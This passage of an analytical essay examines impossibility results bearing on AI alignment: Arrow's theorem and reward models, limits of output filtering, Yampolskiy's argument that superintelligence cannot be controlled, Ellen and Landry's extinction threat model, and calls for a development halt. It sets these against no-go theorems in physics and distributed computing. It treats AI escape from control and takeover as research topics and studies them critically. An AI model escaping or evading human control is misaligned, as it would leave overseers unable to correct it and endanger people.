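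| Any preferences | The rule works whatever rankings people have | Rely on patterns in real opinions, such as broad agreement |
| A consistent ranking | The group ranks all the options without going round in a circle | Choose at random, or leave some comparisons undecided |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group | They usually keep it |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's preference between A and B depends only on how people compare those two | Let other options count as well |
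| No dictator | No one person's preferences always prevail | They usually keep it |

Majority voting fails to give a consistent ranking. Suppose three people rank three responses as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A, so each preference has a two-to-one majority. A reward model cannot reproduce all three majority preferences, because it would have to score A higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

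Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, ties aside, a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no cycle, such as a majority preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If three people rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, about 5.6%. In the paper's model, the probability of at least one cycle rapidly approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

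In the model, each response has a fixed weight, and each person builds a ranking by repeatedly picking a response with probability proportional to its weight, so any response could be anyone's favourite. This assumption suits matters of taste better than questions with one correct answer, on which almost everyone would rank a true response above nonsense.

Designers can avoid the problem by giving up the reward model. In Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, two language models are each trained to produce the response that people would prefer to the other's. Training aims for an equilibrium, in which neither model could do better by changing its strategy. In the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, each model then gives each of A, B and C one third of the time. The method gives up the consistent ranking but preserves some variety in the answers, whereas RLHF without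 any restraint tends to settle on a single response.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out that RLHF also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose three people rank three responses in the order D, E, F and two rank them E, F, D. If people compare only D and E, D wins three to two. If they compare every pair equally often, the reward model ranks the responses by their total wins. D gets 6 wins, E gets 7 and F gets 2, so E now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about D and E.

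Conitzer and colleagues consider this condition the natural one to weaken, but designers must then choose among different methods. In their example, 23 people rank three options. One method counts points for each place in the rankings and selects C. Another repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and selects A. A third drops the narrowest majority in the cycle and selects B.

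*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) extends Arrow's theorem to systems that learn from a sample of people's opinions on a sample of issues. If each issue has three or more options and the system may rank them in any order, no method can guarantee all three of unanimity, a form of independence, and a stable decision whenever opinion isn't evenly divided. With two options per issue, majority voting gets close to the best possible agreement with the population if the sample is large enough.

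Asking people to compare two responses at a time doesn't remove cycles, though. Any single ranking of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the three majorities in the example, so Qiu's guarantee is that the system will find something close to the best available compromise.

Arrow's theorem rules out a fully neutral way of combining everyone's rankings. People still hold elections, which have the same limitation. The theorem also does not limit a system's ability to do what one user with consistent preferences wants, which is enough for alignment in many uses. When a system serves many people, somebody has to choose how to combine their preferences and defend that choice.

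### Conflicting principles about whole populations

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, doubts that Arrow's theorem is the most serious obstacle. Arrow's conditions exclude comparisons of how strongly different people feel, which an AI system might be able to make. Eckersley relies instead on theorems from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. One theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, derives a contradiction from four principles. It treats welfare as a number, with a life just above zero being barely worth living.

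| Comparison | Principle |
|---|---|
| P, a group of people at 100, is at least as good as Q, a huge group at 3 | Some very happy population is at least as good as any population with lives barely worth living |
| R, in which the people in P rise to 101 and many others exist at 1, is at least as good as P | Adding lives worth living and making everyone else better off doesn't make things worse |
| S, with as many people as R but all at 2, is at least as good as R | Equality can outweigh the loss to the best off if enough others gain |
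| Q, with as many people as S but all at 3, is better than S | If two populations are equally large and each is perfectly equal, the happier one is better |

Q is therefore better than S, S is at least as good as R, R is at least as good as P, and P is at least as good as Q, which would make Q better than itself.

Eckersley suggests that a system making high-stakes decisions should be uncertain about its objective. It could leave some comparisons undecided, which means dropping Completeness, as Thornley also does. At least two comparisons in the cycle must then be undecided, because if only one were, the others would settle it. Alternatively, the system could assign probabilities to different rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of the four violations add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a cycle of n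 steps, at least one must be 1/n or more.

An uncertain system still has to act. It could ask a person, do nothing, or choose at random among the reasonable options, but Eckersley considers none of these ideal. The theorem shows that no complete ranking of outcomes satisfies all four principles. A health ministry faces this problem as much as an AI system does, and most AI systems never have to compare populations of different sizes.

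### Probabilities that never reach zero

The support of a language model is the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) considers training that changes these probabilities without removing any response from the support. A typical adjustment multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β sets the strength of the adjustment, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. An exponential is never zero, so a harmful response that was possible before training is still possible afterwards.

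This argument is valid, but it does not show how large the remaining probability is. Suppose 1% of a model's responses are harmful, training multiplies their probability, before rescaling, by the factor in the table, and the model answers a billion requests a day.

| Factor | Probability of harm afterwards | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| e⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | About 68,000 a day |
| e⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | About 460 a day |
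| e⁻²⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | One every 48 days |
| e⁻⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | One every 64 million years |

All four rows satisfy the theorem, though the first would be a serious failure for most products and the last is indistinguishable from zero in practice.

Designers can also drop the theorem's main premise. Some systems choose each token from only the most likely candidates and give all others a probability of exactly zero. Dutt and colleagues exempt such methods from the theorem.

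They also claim that a filter with a limited number of queries always lets some harm through, but this assumes that the filter must choose one of the model's own responses. A filter that may substitute a fixed refusal, like the default output in Melo and colleagues' design, lets no harm through if it recognises every harmful response. Even a filter that must choose could have a negligible failure rate. If it recognises harm perfectly and picks from 16 independent responses, each with a 1% chance of being harmful, it fails only when all 16 are harmful, which has a probability of 10⁻³².

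Dutt and colleagues measured much higher rates. They gave models adversarial prompts and used a filter to select the response with the lowest risk score. For the largest model in their main comparison, the harmful rate fell from 24% with one response to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. The theorem permits a rate of 10⁻³², so it can't explain a plateau near 9%. More likely, the filter's keyword-based score missed some harmful responses, or some prompts produced harmful responses almost every time. The researchers also used a keyword rule to count harmful responses, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

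Another of their theorems does concern recognition. If one-way functions exist, which is a standard but unproved assumption in cryptography, someone can construct models whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can reliably identify. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary models have this property. Dutt and colleagues say they do not claim alignment is impossible, and they recommend methods that change what a model can represent or how it reasons.

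The difference between zero and a very small probability matters most when a system acts very often or when one failure would be catastrophic. "The Alignment Trap" calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second with an error rate of one in a billion will fail about every 11.6 days. That rate would be acceptable if each failure were a clumsy sentence, but if each could kill many people, developers would need a far lower rate and would have trouble confirming it. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in a trillion takes about three trillion tests without a failure, and those tests would have to include the kinds of requests made by people trying to cause harm.

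## The argument for halting AI development without a proof of control

Some impossibility results leave room for imperfect systems that are safe enough. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that a superintelligence could never be safe enough, because a single failure might end humanity. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he tries to prove that people cannot fully control one. He concludes that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it, according to *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, the announcement of his 2024 book.

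His case has nine steps, only some of which are mathematical.

| No. | Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solving the control problem means that people remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence | Definition |
| 2 | Control can be explicit, implicit, aligned or delegated | Classification |
| 3 | No system can obey every explicit order | Theorem about self-contradictory orders |
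| 4 | The other kinds of control sacrifice safety, control or some of each | Judgement |
| 5 | Proofs from other fields make parts of the control problem unsolvable | Theorems, but applying them to AI takes judgement |
| 6 | Nobody has proved that control is possible | Observation about the literature |
| 7 | Partial safety is not enough when failure could mean extinction | Judgement |
| 8 | Anyone who wants to build a superintelligence must first prove that people can control it | Judgement about the burden of proof |
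| 9 | Until someone does, nobody should build one | Conclusion |

The conclusion follows from steps 6 and 8 alone, so it doesn't need the theorems. The theorems support a separate argument, that nobody should ever build a superintelligence because full control is impossible and partial control is not enough.

Yampolskiy's own recommendations are often milder than this. He suggests considering limited moratoriums and partial bans, and he wants more research on AI safety. He also describes a compromise in which people give up some capability in return for some control, and says such a system could be very beneficial with limited risk. He does not extend his objection to narrow systems, and calls a noughts-and-crosses program fully controllable.

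### Four kinds of control and the order "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy explains the four kinds of control with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it calculates that exercise would do them good.

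His proof against explicit control uses the order "Disobey!" A system that follows this order is disobeying, and so is one that refuses it, which means neither is under explicit control.

If the order "Disobey!" refers to itself, the contradiction is real, but it has nothing to do with intelligence, since even the simplest robot cannot obey it. Designers can avoid the problem by building a system that does not accept every possible order. A car that accepts only "stop", "go" and a destination cannot receive the order "Disobey!" A car that understands ordinary language could answer that the order makes no sense, and still stop when the passenger asks.

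Yampolskiy argues against delegated control by criticizing Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He objects that these improved people would be so different from us that the AI would be serving someone else. This is a serious objection to the proposal, but it doesn't apply to every way of delegating decisions.

He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. One reader of von Wendt and Ellen's summary objected that nothing in it supports the claim that no compromise can work, and that the argument depends on unusual meanings of words. Another reader, Linda Linsefors, thought the summary highlighted some of the weakest parts of the paper and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other fields.

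### Limits from other fields

Several of those results come from the theory of regulators, which are devices that keep a system in a desired condition. Under W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. Ashby and Roger Conant also proved that any regulator as successful and simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot control a superintelligence, because they cannot model one.

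The basic form of Ashby's law assumes that a response never gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. An off switch violates that assumption because cutting the power to a chess computer stops it whatever move it is calculating. A superintelligence might prevent people from using the switch, but Ashby's law doesn't show that it would.

Yampolskiy also cites David Wolpert, who proved that no device can control itself and that no two distinguishable devices can control each other. But people need only one-way control over a machine. Wolpert also proved that no general-purpose control device works perfectly in all situations, which leaves open how well a device could work in the situations that matter.

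Yampolskiy also gives his own proof that people cannot predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could predict them accurately could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. This rules out exact predictions at most. A beginner who cannot predict a chess program's next move can still predict that the move will be legal and that the program will win. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions remain possible. Knowing that a system's actions will stay within certain limits may be enough to control it.

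Yampolskiy also relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns arbitrary programs. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has answered such arguments by pointing out that people design AI systems and do not have to control a machine from outer space. Yampolskiy replies that safety-minded researchers have about a 1% chance of building the first human-level AI, an estimate he bases on a leading machine learning conference that attracts more than 10,000 people, about 100 of whom attend its safety workshop. If these researchers are ten times as productive as their colleagues, he puts the chance at 9%. He concludes that people have a 91% chance of having to deal with an arbitrary AI.

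Conference attendance is a poor basis for such a probability. Even if the estimate is right, it is a reason to worry about careless developers but does not extend the theorem to their systems, because each system is still one particular program.

### Ellen and Landry on AI that sustains itself

Remmelt Ellen and his mentor Forrest Landry argue that one kind of AI is uncontrollable in principle. They consider machinery that learns, and that produces and maintains all its own parts without people. Their argument has five steps:

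1. To control its effects on the world, the machinery has to detect them, model them, simulate what will follow, compare the result with a standard and make corrections.
2. It can do each of these only incompletely, and the gaps add up.
3. Some of the effects it misses will help its parts to survive and multiply. Parts with such effects become more common, as in natural selection, even if nobody intended this.
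4. Machines and people need different conditions. For example, manufacturers have to heat silicon dioxide to more than 1,400 °C to make chips.
5. The environment therefore shifts towards conditions that suit the machines, until people can no longer survive.

In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen defines safety as keeping conditions on Earth within the range people need to survive. "Long term" means forever in theory and more than a thousand years in practice. Landry has estimated that the process would cause extinction across the ecosystem in less than 500 years.

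Control can be adequate without being complete. A ship's autopilot cannot track every wave, but it keeps the ship on course by correcting the changes in heading they cause. A machine could similarly monitor temperature and oxygen and correct any change, whatever the cause. Critics add that an AI that cared about people would foresee the danger and act differently, or shut itself down.

Ellen answers that people depend on far more conditions than anyone could monitor, and that correction leaves in place the harmful effects that escape detection. This may be right, but it depends on the empirical questions of how fast such effects build up and how well people or machines can correct them. Ellen acknowledges that the issue is whether more control is possible than is necessary.

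Ellen argues that nobody can guarantee that the risk of extinction will stay below an acceptable level, and distinguishes this from the stronger conclusion that extinction is certain to follow eventually. The weaker conclusion is enough for a precautionary argument against building such machinery, but the stronger one would need a proof, and Ellen's outline leaves out the formal reasoning.

### Two meanings of "impossible"

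In 2008 Yudkowsky distinguished two meanings of "impossible". It can mean that someone has proved a thing impossible from stated axioms, or "I can't see any way to do that". He said he had always used the word in the second sense. The claim that friendly AI is impossible in the first sense covers every design anyone could ever think of, so one counterexample would refute it.

The lack of a proof that control is possible does not show that it is impossible. In 1900 nobody had shown that a powered aeroplane could carry a person, and within four years one had. For centuries nobody had shown that a perpetual motion machine could work either, but that was because none can. Yampolskiy writes that no design for a controllable superintelligence exists, which the missing proof does not establish. The headline of a June 2026 VladTV interview, *AI Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity*, presents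 his estimate, which is a forecast about what people will build and what will happen when they do, and no theorem supports it.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued the opposite some years ago. He said that people usually either solve clean algorithmic problems within ten years or prove them impossible, and that early failures are weak evidence of impossibility. He added that a proof of impossibility would be useful because it would help people agree not to build dangerous systems. Ellen reasonably thinks that funders who have spent tens of millions of dollars looking for a solution should spend a few million on finding out whether one can exist.

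### Who bears the burden of proof

Yampolskiy writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and that people who claim to be able to control a superintelligence should prove it. One of his reasons is that work on an unsolvable problem wastes resources. But researchers often show that a problem is solvable by solving it, so they can't be expected to have the proof before they start.

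His argument is stronger when it concerns danger. People who build a superintelligence would impose a risk on everyone else, and if the result were extinction, nobody could correct the mistake, whereas people could end a delay later. It therefore seems fair to expect developers to show that their systems are safe, rather than expect everyone else to show that the systems are dangerous.

It doesn't follow that developers need a mathematical proof, since regulators approve medicines and aircraft on strong evidence. Yampolskiy also writes that even if someone could build a safe system, nobody could prove that it was safe. If he is right, developers can never meet his condition, so a halt meant to be temporary would become permanent regardless of the evidence.

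Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence would prevent 6 million deaths a year. A ten-year delay would then result in 60 million deaths, which equals the expected loss from a 0.75% chance of extinction with about 8 billion people alive. If ten more years of safety research would reduce the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, waiting would save lives on average. If future generations are counted, a much smaller reduction would justify waiting. The decision therefore depends on how large the risk is and how much research could reduce it, whereas someone who insists on proof would refuse to go ahead at any risk above zero.

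### How a small risk accumulates

In an interview, Yampolskiy also compared lasting control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks this argument into premises, one of which is that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. But not every bug leads to disaster, because a second safeguard may catch what the first one misses. The comparison is also weak, because no known law rules out control in the way the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion.

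The argument is more convincing as a point about probability. If a system has the same chance *r* of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With *r* = 0.1%, this is about 9.5% over a century, and it approaches certainty in the long run. If the yearly risk falls fast enough, the long-run chance can stay well below certainty.

| Yearly risk | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | Without end |
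|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | Certain |
| 0.1% in year 1, half that in year 2, a third in year 3, and so on | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.7% | Certain |
| 0.1% in year 1, then halving every year | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Disaster is eventually certain only if the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. When the risk halves every year, the sum is 0.2%. In the middle row, the sum grows without limit, but so slowly that the chance of disaster would take more than 10³⁰⁰ years to reach 50%.

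The dispute is therefore about whether the yearly risk would fall, and how fast. It might fall as engineers learn from small failures, as they have in aviation, or rise as systems become more capable and more numerous. Nobody has good data on this, and the formula can't settle it. Any constant yearly risk, including that of a large asteroid impact, makes disaster certain over unlimited time, so long-run certainty isn't unique to AI. The risk over a century matters more, because a 9.5% chance of extinction within a hundred years would be a very strong reason not to build a system, even if the risk disappeared afterwards.

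### Calls for a halt that need no theorem

Most recent calls for a halt rely on evidence of danger and on uncertainty. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that the ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Scientists could reach such a consensus without a proof.

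On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models. The complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. The nonprofits rely on a California law against unfair competition and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computers. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported the day after the suit that no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

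Christiano has also warned that AI systems might take over. This is compatible with his view that failure so far is weak evidence of impossibility, because people may not solve a solvable problem in time.

The most common reply to calls for a halt is that rivals would continue. President Trump wants rapid development to keep the United States ahead of China and has mostly encouraged companies to regulate themselves, though he has said he is open to more guardrails. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, answered the 2025 statement by pointing to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. In September 2026, Amodei proposed slowing frontier development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined him. RYT9's *AI ฉลาดมนุษย์อาจสูญพันธุ์!?* said in its headline that the United States and China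 would not stop.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to question whether continuing AI development is in a country's interest, and identifies the harm from losing control as the key variable. Suppose that building a superintelligence gives a country an advantage worth 10 units, and that each country that builds one adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a loss of control that harms everyone. If that loss would do the country 50 units of harm, building is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so it builds. If the harm would be 200, building is worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the country is better off stopping even if its rival continues. But a government that expects the same harm and thinks it would add only one percentage point to the risk would still build, because it would expect to gain 10 − 2 = 8. Governments may therefore need to agree on how dangerous superintelligence is before they can agree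 to stop.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a globally enforced halt that could last for decades. The agreement would also restrict some research, because new methods might need far less computing power and so escape limits on hardware. The paper argues that governments should set conservative limits because nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies.

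Another objection is that a halt would sacrifice the benefits of AI. The investor Geoff Ralston answers it in *Stop!* (2026), a plea to AI developers. He admits that nobody knows whether advanced models will take control, but wants "clear evidence" of safety before anyone builds AI that rapidly improves itself. In the meantime, he would continue work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and expand the use of existing models. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) instead gives control and limits on what systems know priority over limits on how intelligent they are.

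## When an impossibility result rightly ends a line of research

People who call for a halt to AI development mostly argue that it is dangerous. Scientists have more often dropped a line of research because they thought it could not succeed, and philosophers disagree about when a theorem justifies doing so.

### Dardashti's five lessons

Dardashti draws five lessons from the way no-go theorems are built:

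1. They have more parts than people usually state.
2. The theorem does not settle which part to give up.
3. No single conclusion therefore follows from it, and scientists who trust different parts can reasonably draw different ones.
4. The mathematical representation deserves more attention, because experiments can seldom favour one representation over a more general one.
5. At first, people should read a no-go theorem as a list of ways to go on.

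Dardashti concludes that these theorems are excellent tools for developing theories but "(at first) unreliable tools in stopping research programmes".

The French physicist Pierre Duhem made the second point about experiments in 1906. Physicists need several hypotheses to derive a prediction, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of them is wrong. One of his examples was the particle theory of light, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. Duhem wrote that this refuted the particle theory as a whole, but that physicists could have built a better theory on the same idea if they had cared to. Einstein had proposed a new kind of light particle in 1905. Duhem thought that scientists could identify the faulty hypothesis only by "good sense", and that they might take a long time to agree on it.

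An impossibility theorem should make it easier to decide whether to stop research, because it lists premises that researchers can question. But the list can be incomplete, as it was in Coleman and Mandula's theorem.

Dardashti also cites four historical cases in which physicists evaded a theorem: von Neumann's, Coleman and Mandula's, Nielsen and Ninomiya's, and Weinberg and Witten's. But Dardashti doesn't count the theorems that nobody has evaded, so we can't tell whether these are four out of five or four out of four hundred. Counting them would be hard, because a theorem that stops research at once leaves little historical record. Some of the evasions also achieved only part of the original goal. Supersymmetry, for example, never explained why the neutron is heavier than the proton.

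The main argument, which doesn't depend on these examples, is that people must be certain of every other part of a theorem before they can read it as proof that a goal is impossible. That is true, but people deciding what to work on need only good odds. The argument also applies equally to theorems that held and theorems that didn't, so it can't help anyone tell them apart.

The words "at first" imply that the judgement can improve with time. Dardashti accepts that the case for impossibility gets stronger if theorists try other representations and meet new no-go theorems or absurd physical consequences. For instance, some theorists have tried to explain quantum statistics by changing the rules of probability, either by weakening the rule that the probabilities of exclusive events add up or by allowing negative probabilities. Others have since proved no-go theorems against some proposals of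 this kind.

Nobody can finish this work, because no complete list of mathematical structures exists, but confidence in an impossibility result can still grow. For sixty years, attempts to rescue local hidden variables have either failed or dropped one of Bell's premises. A physicist who declines to try again while keeping all of those premises is not misreading the theorem.

### Whether negative results postpone the real work

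Laudisa objects to the search for no-go theorems itself, which he says has become an industry. In his view, physicists should first specify what quantum theory describes and then ask which problems remain, but proving general negative results lets them put off that "really hard job". He also criticizes the generality that those who prove such theorems usually value, because it detaches the theorems from the alternative theories that people have actually proposed.

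One of Laudisa's examples is a 2011 theorem by Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner that no extension of quantum mechanics can predict results better than quantum mechanics does. Their proof requires any additional information to be accessible at all times. The particle positions in Bohm's theory are only partly accessible, so the theorem doesn't cover Bohm's theory, which Laudisa regards as the one serious candidate.

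*No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics* (Oldofredi, 2019) extends the complaint to a theorem David Malament published in 1996. Malament proved that, under conditions meant to combine quantum mechanics with relativity, the probability of detecting a particle in any bounded region is zero. Many philosophers concluded that the world consists of fields, not particles. Oldofredi replies that the theorem concerns detection, and that a particle can have a position that a standard position measurement doesn't reveal.

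His example is a particle in Bohm's theory that circles the centre of a trap at a rate that depends on its distance from the centre. The wave that guides it returns to its original form after a fixed time. Measuring the position at the start or after that time gives the same statistics for every possible wave, so quantum mechanics represents both measurements by the same operator, even though the particle has usually moved. Oldofredi concedes that the existing particle versions of quantum field theory are not yet relativistic. They therefore don't achieve what Malament ruled out, but they do show that inferring "nonexistent" from "undetectable" needs a separate argument.

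Oldofredi defends another theorem that Laudisa attacks. Bohm's theory seems to need a preferred standard of simultaneity, and in 2011 Nicolas Gisin asked whether any deterministic hidden-variable theory could do without one. Write *a* and *b* for Alice's and Bob's settings and λ for the hidden variables. Observers in relative motion can disagree about who measured first. For an observer who sees Alice go first, her result can depend only on her own setting and the hidden variables, so it is F(*a*, λ). For an observer who sees Bob go first, it may depend on his setting too, so it is S(*a*, *b*, λ). If the theory treats all observers alike, then

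F(*a*, λ) = S(*a*, *b*, λ),

and Bob's setting makes no difference. The same holds for Bob's result. The theory is therefore local, and Bell's theorem excludes it.

Laudisa answers that Gisin's variables are nonlocal in name only, because they work locally for whoever measures first. He also asks what happens for an observer for whom both measurements happen at once. He finds Bohm's theory more instructive because its equation of motion uses a single time for all the particles, which explains the conflict with relativity. Oldofredi replies that Alice's result could hardly depend on a choice Bob hasn't made yet.

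Oldofredi has the stronger argument in this exchange. Bohm's equation shows why one theory conflicts with relativity, but only a general theorem can show that rewriting the equation won't remove the conflict. A theorist who wants to keep both determinism and the quantum predictions now knows which requirement has to change. Detlef Dürr and colleagues have explored one possibility, in which the quantum state determines an order of events.

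Laudisa's complaint is still a fair warning against drawing conclusions about what exists from premises that no actual theory needs. But researchers can both prove no-go theorems and study particular theories, as Bell did when he came to his theorem by studying Bohm's theory.

### How long to continue

In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a standard for judging whole research programmes. A programme has a hard core that its supporters won't give up and a belt of other assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. It is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which experiments confirm, and degenerating if they only accommodate what others have already found. By this standard, a no-go theorem alone doesn't settle whether a programme should end, because supporters can change an assumption in the belt. The programme should then be judged by whether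 the change leads to new predictions and whether experiments confirm some of them.

Because degenerating programmes sometimes recover, Lakatos allowed scientists to stay with one as long as they were honest about its record. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard without a time limit forbids nothing. Lakatos answered that journals could still refuse to publish the programme's papers and foundations could refuse to fund it.

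Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) distinguishes accepting a theory from pursuing it. On this view, scientists should accept the theories that have solved the most problems, but they can reasonably pursue one that has solved few if it is now solving them faster than its rivals. If a theory conflicts with a well-supported principle, the conflict is a conceptual problem that scientists weigh against the theory's successes. A no-go theorem would therefore do the most damage to a programme with few successes.

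The two standards can lead to different judgments of the same theory. Bohm's theory does badly by Lakatos's standard because it predicts nothing new, but it does better by Laudan's, which counts it as progress to remove conceptual problems such as why a measurement has one definite result.

### The Paris Academy and the circle squarers

On 3 May 1775, the Paris Academy of Sciences voted to stop receiving or examining papers on squaring the circle, although it had no theorem proving the task impossible. According to Jacob, the ban also covered trisecting angles and perpetual-motion machines, but the minutes name only the circle.

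The occasion was a paper by a valet of the Duke of Orléans, who made π equal to 256/81, about 3.160, after defining the square root of a number as one eighth of it. Archimedes had proved that π is less than 22/7, about 3.143. The Academy had received more than 300 papers on the subject since 1686, and it gave four reasons for refusing more:

- James Gregory and Newton had offered proofs that a more general problem, squaring any sector of a circle, was impossible.
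- Seventy years of experience had shown that corrections persuaded nobody.
- Many authors believed a false rumour that governments had promised a large reward.
- The obsession had ruined families.

Jacob thinks the Academy exaggerated the last point, since only about ten of some 150 authors behaved unreasonably. One was a doctor in Lyon who promised a large sum to anyone who could refute him. A member of the Academy refuted him, and a court had to make the doctor pay.

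The members had disagreed for decades about what to do. Some patiently explained each mistake, and one of them, Edme-Sébastien Jeaurat, wrote nearly all the reports for more than ten years. Jean d'Alembert thought the effort was wasted, and once reported only that a paper was worth nothing. Jeaurat took on other duties in 1775, and d'Alembert's side won.

The strongest mathematical evidence available to the Academy was Johann Lambert's recent proof that π is not a ratio of two whole numbers, which attracted little notice. The proof did not settle whether a circle can be squared, because the square root of 2 is not such a ratio either, and anyone can construct it as the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1. The Academy had even less evidence against perpetual motion, since physicists did not establish the general law of conservation of energy until the 1840s.

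The decision was still reasonable, because anyone could continue to work on the problem and publish the result. If the Academy had been wrong, the main harm would have been a delay in recognising a correct solution. The Academy also remained willing to consider a proof of impossibility. In 1777 it reviewed "On the impossibility of squaring the circle", which Jacob suspects members hoped would contain such a proof, but which instead contained speculation about indivisible round bodies.

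Jacob suggests the old ban may have done more serious harm. In 1873 Charles Hermite proved that the number *e* is transcendental, meaning it is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The same result for π would prove that squaring the circle is impossible, but Hermite declined to attempt it, and Jacob wonders whether the ban had made the subject disreputable. Hermite gave a simpler reason in his letter, warning that the proof would take considerable effort. Lindemann proved that π is transcendental nine years later by extending Hermite's method.

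### The consensus theorem

Suppose several computers hold parts of a bank's records and must all record a transfer or all discard it. Computer scientists already knew how to guarantee this kind of agreement, called consensus, if the computers work in step. They argued for five to ten years about what was possible otherwise, according to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008). Fischer, Lynch and Paterson settled the question in 1985 with a real proof, though it rules out less than the title of their paper, *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, suggests.

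Fischer and colleagues proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee that a group of computers will reach a decision if even one of them may stop without warning. Each computer starts with a 0 or a 1, and all that decide must choose the same value. The proof assumes that every message eventually arrives intact, but with no limit on how long it takes or how slowly a computer runs. The computers have no synchronised clocks and cannot tell a dead computer from a slow one.

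A state of the system is open if it could still lead to either decision. The first step of the proof is to show that some starting state is open. The starting states can be lined up so that neighbours differ in only one computer's value. If every starting state already fixed the decision, somewhere in the line one that leads to 0 would be next to one that leads to 1. But if the computer on which they differ stops before doing anything, the others cannot tell the two starting states apart, so they must decide the same way in both.

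Next, the proof shows that the network can deliver any waiting message and still leave the system open, provided it may deliver other messages first. Otherwise there would be a point at which delivering the message at once forces one decision, but delivering it after one further event forces the other. There are two cases:

- If the further event involves a different computer, the order makes no difference. Both orders lead to the same state, which cannot force two decisions.
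- If it involves the same computer, suppose that computer pauses. The others have to decide without it, because it may be dead. When it wakes up, either order of events is still possible, so their decision would have to be both 0 and 1.

By repeating this step, the network can deliver every message without the computers ever deciding. No computer fails in that sequence, and the procedure gets stuck only because it has to allow for a failure.

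Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result didn't make the problem unsolvable in practice, and suggested more realistic assumptions about timing or a weaker guarantee. They also gave a procedure that works if a majority of the computers are running at the start and none stops later.

Michael Ben-Or had already weakened the guarantee in 1983 by letting the computers toss coins when they disagree. If five computers each toss a coin, all five coins match with probability 1/16, so the chance of no match in 100 rounds is about 0.16%. The probability that the computers disagree forever is zero, although it is still conceivable.

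Other designers changed the assumption about timing. Leslie Lamport's Paxos procedure never lets two computers decide differently, however slow the network is, and it reaches a decision once messages arrive promptly for long enough. Google's Chubby service, which coordinates large groups of machines, is built on Paxos. Paxos can still stall, as the theorem implies, but engineers use time-outs to make that rare.

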